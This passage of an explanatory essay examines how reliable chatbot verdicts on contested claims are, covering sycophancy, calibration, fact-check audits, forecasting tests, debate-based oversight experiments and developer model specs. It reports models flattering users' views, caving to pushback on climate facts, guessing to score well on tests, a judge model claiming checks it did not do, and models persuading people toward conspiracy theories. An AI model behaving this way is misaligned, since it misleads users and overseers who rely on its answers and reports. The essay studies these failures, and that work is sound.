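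Users can also reduce sycophancy by asking questions instead of stating their views. Earlier experiments described in *SWAY* (2026) found substantially more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when they wrote in the first person. "Did the $20 wage reduce employment?" is therefore a safer prompt than "I think the $20 wage killed jobs." Turning off a chatbot's memory removes another source of bias. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could remove some of this bias itself by comparing its answer with one produced without the user's history.

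A remedy for sycophancy can go too far. Haiku 4.5 was the least sycophantic model in Nogueira's study, but in debates the researchers classed it as contrarian on 21.1% of topics, where it disagreed with both the supporter and the opponent. Its verdict on those topics depended on the user as much as a sycophant's would. Kimi K2.5 showed the same fault when it moved away from stated opinions.

A model can also ignore good arguments. In the example above, one that stays at 70% after reading the new study is making a mistake, yet a test that only counts changed answers would reward it. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) guards against part of this problem by trying its anti-sycophancy prompts on users whose beliefs are correct as well as on users whose beliefs are wrong. Researchers could also test each model with both good evidence and empty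 pressure, and score it as follows:

Score = share of answers changed after good evidence − share changed after empty pressure

A model that changes its answer after 80% of good arguments and 10% of empty challenges scores 70 points, the difference between the two rates. A model that always or never changes its answer scores zero. To score models on contested claims, researchers would first have to agree on which arguments are good, and economists who disagree about the $20 wage may disagree about that too.

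## How well does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A user who keeps their own opinion out of a question still has to decide how much to trust the answer. Chatbots seldom give a numerical confidence unless asked, so most people judge confidence from tone, but a guess can sound as confident as a well-founded answer.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce when they guess, to the way developers train and test models. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

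Models would make some errors even if their training text contained no mistakes. They learn spelling easily because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model cannot tell an unfamiliar person's true birthday from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. They conclude that if 20% of arbitrary facts such as birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after its first stage of training. The exact estimate in an obscure economics paper is a similar kind of fact, since its sign might be predicted from economic theory but its second decimal place could not.

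Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The expected score from answering is:

Expected score = chance of being right − (chance of being wrong × penalty)

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, answering is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 3-point penalty, answering is better only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

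| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 | 0 |

A model that is 60% confident should therefore answer on the first kind of test and abstain on the second, even though it has the same information in both cases. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t ÷ (1 − t), which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

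Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, the second model ranks higher, 70 to 60, despite giving 30 false answers. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the second model's score falls to −20 and the first model's stays at 60. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, abstaining may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

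This argument does more to explain why models answer when they are unsure than why they sound certain. A test that marks only the answer would give full credit to "2025, but I'm only 60% sure", so it doesn't penalize expressing doubt, but it gives developers no reason to train models to do so. Raters in post-training may also prefer confident answers, which would widen the gap between how certain models sound and how accurate they are. The argument is also theoretical, and doesn't establish how much of a current chatbot's error comes from the way tests are scored. Three of its four proponents work at OpenAI, which trains models on incentives of this kind.

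The right threshold for a user depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone settling an argument over dinner can accept a verdict on the $20 wage given with 60% confidence, but a restaurant chain deciding whether to close branches probably can't. For a contested claim, "I don't know" is honest but not very useful, because the user may already know that economists disagree. A probability with reasons would be more useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out degrees of uncertainty.

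### How often chatbots are wrong

Error rates for 2026 products depend heavily on what researchers ask and what they count as a mistake. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and Grok's rate was nearly 52%. Forum AI later found errors in nearly 40% of election answers from eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave the deadline to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania as 3 November, which is election day and a week after the true deadline.

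Forum AI graded the first set of answers with its own AI model, so some of the errors may be the grader's. Counting answers with at least one error also makes long answers look worse. If each statement is right 97% of the time and mistakes are independent, an answer with 15 statements has a 37% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 has a 60% chance. This may partly explain why Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors.

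In a University College London study for UNESCO, AI models answered straightforward factual questions about climate change correctly about 90% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. When asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. Accuracy was 33.8% on questions about the combined effects of two climate policies. A user who learned to trust a model on the factual questions would be far too confident in its policy answers, unless the model became less confident in them too.

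Accuracy also varied by language, from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, so an equally confident answer is less trustworthy in Swahili. In a separate experiment, all 15 models tested eventually endorsed false climate claims when users kept disputing correct answers. Eight in ten of the switches to a wrong answer came after the first mild disagreement. A confident first answer was evidently a poor sign that the model would stick to it. However, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots kept rejecting well-known theories about vote rigging even when users insisted, according to UA.News.

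### Asking the same question every day

Most tests use each question once or a few times. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

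Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Gemini and Claude sometimes stated the old figure as if it still applied. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July.

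Several models also left out caveats. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied throughout the UK. Such an answer can be correct for many readers and mislead the rest, which makes the error harder to notice than an invented figure.

The answers also changed from day to day. Several models sometimes said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes said 2022. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. Fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so the result still included arrivals on 1 August. A figure that precise looks like an official statistic, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that the chatbot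 had calculated it.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate, but repeating them revealed inconsistency that a single answer would hide. If a model says 2025 on seven days out of ten and 2022 on the other three, its behaviour is uncertain even though each answer sounds sure. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers already use inconsistent answers to related questions to detect hallucinations.

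Users can do the same by asking again in a new conversation. If the answer changes, that is a good reason to check further, although a chatbot with web search may just have found different pages. A consistent answer is weaker evidence that it is correct, because a model could give the old £8.86 rate every day.

Inconsistency matters more if people don't look for it. Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, says chatbots that answer questions about public services should be open about uncertainty because current systems are highly inconsistent. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the institute's work also highlights that people tend to follow bad advice from automated systems, either because they miss signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

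### Why rejecting propaganda is an easier test

Chatbots did fairly well on deliberate falsehoods in an experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* in August 2026. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, on 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot asked this question pointed out the false premise.

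In NPR's 30-question test, chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. They failed less often than traditional search engines, which NPR counted as failing when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were not typical of normal use and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. With so few questions, a chatbot's 75% success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between products could be due to chance.

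This result is a good reason to prefer a chatbot to the first page of search results when checking a suspicious story. It is much weaker evidence about contested claims. All 30 narratives were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have got a perfect score. In a dispute such as the one about the $20 wage, rejecting every claim would mean denying both that the law reduced employment and that it did not.

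Someone had also usually established the truth before the chatbot answered. In October 2026, NewsGuard found Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeating a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate from a video probably altered with AI. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the same tools referred to their work, UA.News reports. When no correction has been published, a chatbot has to examine the evidence itself, and Full Fact has documented failures at this. Grok, for instance, identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. No fact-checker can publish a correction that settles how the $20 wage affected employment, because experts disagree about it.

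Success on settled questions can even hide poor confidence on contested ones. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. It gets 95 of 100 settled questions right, but only 11 of 20 contested ones:

| Questions | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 settled | 95 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 20 contested | 11 | 55% | 95% | 40 points |
| All 120 | 106 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |

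The model's overall expected calibration error is only 0.07, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is nearly six times as large on contested claims.

### Letting events decide

Forecasts provide a cleaner test than comparisons with expert opinion or fact-checks, because they can be scored against what actually happens. The model also can't repeat a published answer, since none exists when it makes the forecast.

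An AI won a 2026 seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. This is good evidence that AI systems can compete at forecasting, but a single win doesn't show how much better the winner was, because luck affects the top rankings in any tournament. It also doesn't show how well an ordinary chatbot would do, because a system built for forecasting may search for news and combine many predictions before it answers.

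*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) compared GPT-4o's economic forecasts with those of professionals. GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025, as 2,368 different people, each described in a short biography. The median forecasts of this simulated panel and the human panel had very similar accuracy on inflation, growth and unemployment. GPT-4o also stayed competitive on the surveys from 2024 and 2025, after its training cutoff.

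The evidence from after the cutoff is limited because the six surveys seem to cover only one year's outcomes. The researchers scored each forecast against the first annual figure published after the year ended, and only 2024 had ended when they presented the results in November 2025. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may do better.

The simulated forecasters agreed with each other far more than their accuracy justified. For inflation in the following year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human panel. In the typical survey, the middle half of the simulated forecasts were identical. If agreement is taken as a sign of confidence, the simulated panel appeared about six times as confident as the experts, though it was about as accurate. Removing the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the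 2,368 simulated forecasters were in effect repeated runs of one forecaster.

### When the test is on the past

Researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting years for results. But a model trained in 2024 may have learned the 2022 inflation rate from its training data. Telling it to answer as if it were 2021, and giving it only the data available then, doesn't undo that training. Even without the exact figure, the information that prices rose sharply in 2022 would be enough for the model to beat economists who had to forecast without it.

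Suppose a model and a panel of economists are equally skilled at forecasting, each with an average error of 1 percentage point. They are tested on 100 past events, and the model has memorized the exact outcomes of 30. Its average error on the test falls to 0.7 points, and it beats the economists in those 30 cases and about half of the other 70, or about 65% of the time. On future events, its average error returns to 1 point and it beats them half the time.

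In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024), simulated forecasters predicted real GDP and unemployment more accurately than the human forecasters in 63% to 81% of the American surveys between 1990 and 2023. A forecaster no more skilled than the humans could achieve those rates by remembering between 26% and 62% of the outcomes and beating them on half of the rest.

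Memory may not explain the result. Hansen and colleagues restricted the model's inputs to information available at the time, found that models struggled to recall historical data, and ran a further test on 2024. But the calculation shows that a little memory would be enough to make a tie look like a win, so forecasts made after the training cutoff deserve much more weight.

Hansen and colleagues also gave their model the previous median forecasts of the human panel it was compared with. Without those forecasts in the prompt, the model's average error on real GDP rose by 53% to 757%. Removing the recent economic data raised it by only 8% to 37%. Much of the model's skill therefore seems to have come from improving on human forecasts, which may be why the researchers recommend using models to support forecasters instead of replacing them.

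### What a good forecaster may still not know

A model could pass all these tests and still be wrong about what a policy does. Suppose California raises its fast-food wage again and fast-food employment falls by 1% over the next year. Two models both predicted exactly that:

| | Change expected without the rise | Expected effect of the rise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +2% | −3% | −1% |
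| Second model | −1% | 0% | −1% |

The two forecasts are equally accurate, yet one implies that the minimum wage rise eliminated many jobs and the other that it eliminated none. The outcome can't be used to decide between them because nobody observes California without the rise. A record of good forecasts in states that didn't raise their minimum wages would make a model's estimate of California's employment without the rise more believable. But someone would still have to argue that those states resemble California, and Clemens and Dube already disagree about that.

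In a randomised experiment, the group that doesn't receive the treatment stands in for what would have happened without it. That makes Vivalt's test of predictions about new studies more relevant to causal claims than a record of forecasting GDP or elections. Climate researchers can also use a simulator to get outcomes with and without a policy. The University College London team checked its policy questions against En-ROADS, a program that can calculate the effects of climate policies separately and together. But matching En-ROADS shows only that a model agrees with the simulator, whose assumptions may be wrong.

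No one can directly score a model's confidence in a causal verdict. If a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that the $20 wage reduced employment, no later event will show whether the claim is true. Researchers can only compare confidence with accuracy on questions that do get answers, then judge whether the result applies to claims like this one. Results on the most similar questions are mixed. Models gave ranges of about the right width for the results of new experiments, but their confidence on economists' panel questions was no better a guide to accuracy than a constant figure, and they usually failed to recognise when a study had found no significant effect.

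## Do debates or panels of models give better verdicts?

Nobody can directly score a model's verdict on a contested claim, so some people try to improve how models reach their verdicts. They can have two sides argue in front of a model, or ask several models and take a vote.

### Hanson's debates with a model as judge

The economist Robin Hanson sets out a debate format in *LLM-judged policy debates*. Two debaters agree on a policy claim and choose a model to judge it. All three write an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert results, and the model responds with its own analysis and a new position. After three such rounds, the model gives its verdict.

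Hanson's premise is that conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with details that experts know, but that when experts point this out, people usually accuse them of political bias. He thinks models have learned most of these details but still repeat the conventional wisdom when asked a simple question. They miss the conflict unless someone points it out, which is the debaters' job.

He doesn't test this premise. Gürdal and Torul's results don't test it either, because their prompt told models to answer as expert economists. The format also works best where economists largely agree and the public doesn't, because debaters can point the model to the agreed findings. It suits the California dispute less well, since one debater would cite Clemens and the other Dube, and the model would have to decide whose choice of comparison states to accept.

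One of the two objections Hanson's readers raised was that models are so easy to manipulate that the debate would become a "game of magic phrases". Models do often yield to a user who argues for one side. Having debaters on both sides should offset some of this, but the more persuasive debater might win even when wrong. The order of the arguments can also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters write simultaneously because earlier research found that judges can favour the second speaker. Hanson gives both debaters the same deadline, but the judging model still reads one analysis first, so it would be worth running it again with the order swapped.

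The other objection was to Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse models of political bias. A reader replied that all sides already make this accusation, and that nobody can refute it because nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. This seems right, although both debaters would have accepted the model in advance and a published transcript would let others check the sources. Hanson's suggestion of first training the model on an agreed framework, such as economic efficiency, might make the problem worse. A transfer of income from restaurant owners to their employees isn't a gain in efficiency, so anyone who values that transfer would think the framework favoured one side from the start.

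### Experiments with an answer key

Most research on debate comes from AI safety, where researchers want to know whether people or weaker models can supervise systems that know more than they do. Typically, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers compare this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views about the pandemic and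 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance.

The comparison may flatter debate, because the researchers recruited its judges from people who had already done the consultancy task, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The average for consultancy also hides two very different results. People were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer, but only 37% of the time after hearing one argue for the wrong answer. If a consultant had been right 70% of the time and equally persuasive, consultancy would have done as well as debate:

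0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% = 70%

A more reliable consultant would have done better. Debate therefore seems most useful when nobody knows how reliable the consultant is, as is usually the case with contested claims.

Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Guessing between the two answers would have given 50%, so debate corrected many mistaken beliefs but didn't make people good judges of the subject. When weaker models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

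*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps a weaker judge, using programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. One model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For one of those pairs, a simpler prompt halved the gain. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

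*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case where debate helped the judge and one where it didn't. In the first, the critic gave an impossible input that the proposed program would accept, and the judge worked through it and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero. The judge claimed to have checked this, but it rejected the objection by relying on a special case that wasn't in the program.

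### Questions without an answer key

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions on which people disagree, including political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models compared two short arguments than when they answered directly, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged a debate.

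Asking a model to judge can therefore change its answer from "this is debatable" to a win for one side. This may be partly because the judging prompts asked about qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so a well-written argument could win without being right. Hanson's score from 0 to 100 would at least allow a verdict that the evidence is balanced.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models debate. They found, for example, that GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of cases no matter which model supplied the arguments. But the tie rate doesn't show which side won the other debates, so the arguments may have affected verdicts more than the researchers suggest.

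The gains from debate probably carry over only partly to contested claims. Rahman and colleagues supplied factual sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation sources for the false one, so people could notice the difference in quality. In a debate over the $20 wage, though, both sides could cite serious economists. The judges in the programming experiment could test an objection by tracing the code. A voter could similarly check whether the model misquoted Dube or left out Reich, but not whether it relied on the wrong comparison states. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to less clear-cut questions.

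*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative alternative to debate that reduces a disagreement to simpler points a weak judge can verify. In the California dispute, one such point might be whether employment in California and the comparison states followed the same path before the law. With agreement on that point, the voter would know more about what the dispute depends on, but not what effect the law had.

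### Why fifteen models are not fifteen judges

A panel of models can correct one model's mistake only if the others don't make it too. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, statisticians can estimate how many independent judges they are worth:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Fifteen judges count as fifteen independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if the correlation is 1, because they all make the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.65, they count as 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.65), or about 1.5. Adding more judges at that correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.65, also about 1.5.

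*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations on questions with answer keys. Judges in the first paper chose the better of two responses, while judges in the second mainly decided how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
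|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, so high accuracy and different developers don't guarantee independence. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. But his answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so the majority counted as correct by definition, which favours the human panels.

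The formula uses the correlation between errors, which is usually lower than the correlation between votes because judges also agree when they are right. Suppose models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two will give the same answer to 82% of the questions, and their votes will have a correlation of 0.64, even though their errors are uncorrelated. Someone who put 0.64 into the formula would conclude that fifteen of these models are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, when they are equivalent to fifteen. For the same reason, the high agreement among models on economists' panel questions can't go directly into the formula.

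*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. But this measure also needs an answer key, so nobody can calculate the effective number for a panel's verdict on the $20 wage. Users can only guess it from results on other kinds of question.

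Voting can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about 14% where the vote was wrong. But a user without an answer key can't tell which model is best. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised accuracy among groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining models' verdicts produced a significant gain.

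Knowing whether models disagree is more useful. The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% of the time when at least one disagreed. If ChatGPT and Gemini disagree about the $20 wage, that is a good reason to look at the studies.

### Checks a user can run

A user can quickly check a verdict by reversing the question. They can ask whether the $20 wage reduced employment, then start a new conversation and ask whether employment held up, or list the possible answers in the opposite order. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to prefer the first of two responses, even though the prompt included a warning against this. The user shouldn't rely on a verdict that flips, but one that stays the same may still be wrong, because models can share errors that don't depend on wording. When Kohli reworded the question or reversed the order of the labels,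 the panel's effective number stayed at about 2.2.

Hiding one's own view from the model takes no extra effort, and the experiments on sycophancy support doing so. But it can't correct a mistake that the model would make no matter who asked.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique helped judges about as much as a full debate with rebuttals, which indirectly supports asking a model for the strongest contrary study. In the California dispute, a user could ask for the best study that reached the opposite conclusion and what it did differently. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree with the proposed solution. Users should similarly tell the model that it can answer "there isn't one", since a model told to find fault may invent a problem.

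Opening the sources also matters, because critiques helped only the judges that checked them. In the two pairs of models where debate failed, adding a critic made judges less likely to check anything themselves. The share of their correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 82% to 31% in one pair and from 67% to 53% in the other. Opening a study lets a user see which wage rise and years it covers and compare its finding with the model's description. It doesn't show what the model left out, so it works best after asking for the contrary study.

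## How should a model answer a disputed question, given its influence on people?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a disputed claim probably stop at its first answer, so the form of that answer matters. If someone asks whether California's $20 minimum wage reduced fast-food employment, a model could respond in at least four ways:

| Form of answer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, the law reduced fast-food employment in California. About 3% of the industry's jobs disappeared in the first year." |
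| Verdict with a probability and reasons | "The law probably reduced employment slightly, and I'd put the chance at about 65%. One team estimates a loss of 1.5% to 3% after a year, but another economist gets results near zero from the same data by weighting the comparison states differently." |
| Map of positions | "Clemens and colleagues estimate that the law cut employment by 1.5% to 3% in its first year, while Reich finds no loss and Dube's estimates fall on both sides of zero. Much of the disagreement is about which places to compare with California." |
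| Refusal | "This is a politically sensitive question, so I can't take a side. I'd suggest consulting a range of trusted sources." |

The plain verdict is the easiest answer to use, but it omits the dispute. Readers would not learn from it that Reich and Dube reached different results, so they would have little reason to check further.

The second answer gives a direction and a reason to doubt it. But its 65% looks like a measurement, although no later event can show whether it was right. "Probably, but not by much" may be more honest from a model that can't reliably tell a 65% chance from a 75% one.

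The summary of the debate is accurate and names people whose work the user can look up, but it leaves the hardest step, weighing the evidence, to someone who can't assess Dube's reweighting. That person may reasonably conclude that both answers are equally likely.

If a model refuses to answer, the user gets no help and goes back to the columnist or candidate they would otherwise have relied on. Refusing may not be neutral either. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI has written that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

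### When balance misleads

A summary that gives each side one sentence does little harm when the evidence is close to even, but it creates false balance when the evidence favours one side. The table gives a rough idea of the harm by showing the average Brier score (lower is better) for each of three beliefs that readers might come away with.

| What readers believe afterwards | Evidence supports a 55% chance | Evidence supports a 90% chance |
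|---|---|---|
| The favoured side is certainly right | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Each side is equally likely to be right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The probability that the evidence supports | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When the evidence is nearly even, the plain verdict does serious damage and the balanced map does almost none. When the evidence is strong, the plain verdict is almost as good as the exact probability, and the balanced map leaves readers badly informed. A model therefore has to judge how strong the evidence is before it chooses a form of answer, which requires the same skill at weighing evidence that the balanced map seemed to make unnecessary.

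A commenter in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of an early draft of OpenAI's guidelines, makes a similar complaint, calling OpenAI's approach to balance "well-intentioned but crude." The commenter notes that institutions often present both sides because they don't want to look biased. They propose making models much more aware of the difference between facts and values. This would help with "Should the minimum wage rise?" but less with whether the $20 wage reduced employment.

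### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed advice on style but kept a firmer rule that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks someone wants to hear.

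In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good answer explains the decision and gives both supporters' and critics' views, while the bad one adopts the critics' view without telling the user.

This rule clearly forbids the sycophancy of selecting evidence to suit the user's politics. But the good answer in the example lays out the different positions, and the example doesn't show what a model should do if the evidence strongly favours one of them. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases, which seems fair here.

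A question can also contain a disputed premise, such as "Why did the $20 wage destroy so many jobs?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention that an August update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The premise about the wage is neither clearly false nor unsupported, because Clemens and colleagues did find losses. A model would side with them if it accepted the premise without comment, and with Reich if it corrected it. It should probably point out the dispute before explaining why jobs might have disappeared.

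The Spec's values can conflict on contested claims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, and should help users make their own decisions. If a model has good grounds for thinking one side is right, saying so will influence the user's decision. Keeping quiet would leave the user less influenced by the model but also less informed.

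Allowing people to request a particular perspective creates another conflict. A user who asks a model for the best case against a higher minimum wage knows the answer will be one-sided, but if a developer gives that instruction, the people using its product may not know. A model's objectivity therefore protects users less reliably in an app built on the model than in an ordinary chatbot, unless the developer discloses the instruction.

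According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI emphasizes principles and rules of action. Outsiders can test whether a model follows a rule more easily than whether it has good character, but a model with good character might better handle cases that no rule covers. A model could follow the rule or have the right character and still weigh the studies on the $20 wage badly.

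Governments have also begun to set limits on AI's influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites a 2025 US executive order on "Preventing Woke AI" and European Union rules against harmful manipulation as evidence that concerns about this influence carry legal weight. Bias and manipulation are different faults, since a model could favour one side while arguing openly and honestly, or use manipulative tactics for whichever side the user asked it to support. Fear of complaints about bias may also push developers to have models describe the competing positions or refuse to answer, because any verdict on the minimum wage will displease some people.

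Written norms don't guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts drawn from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's guidelines, and used language models to score the answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions. This is valuable on contested questions, but a model could also do it on a question that the evidence has settled.

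OpenAI made the free version of GPT-6 less flattering on the day it revised the Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

### How much answers change what people believe

The form of an answer would matter less if people could tell good arguments from bad ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether they can in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

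| Model | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

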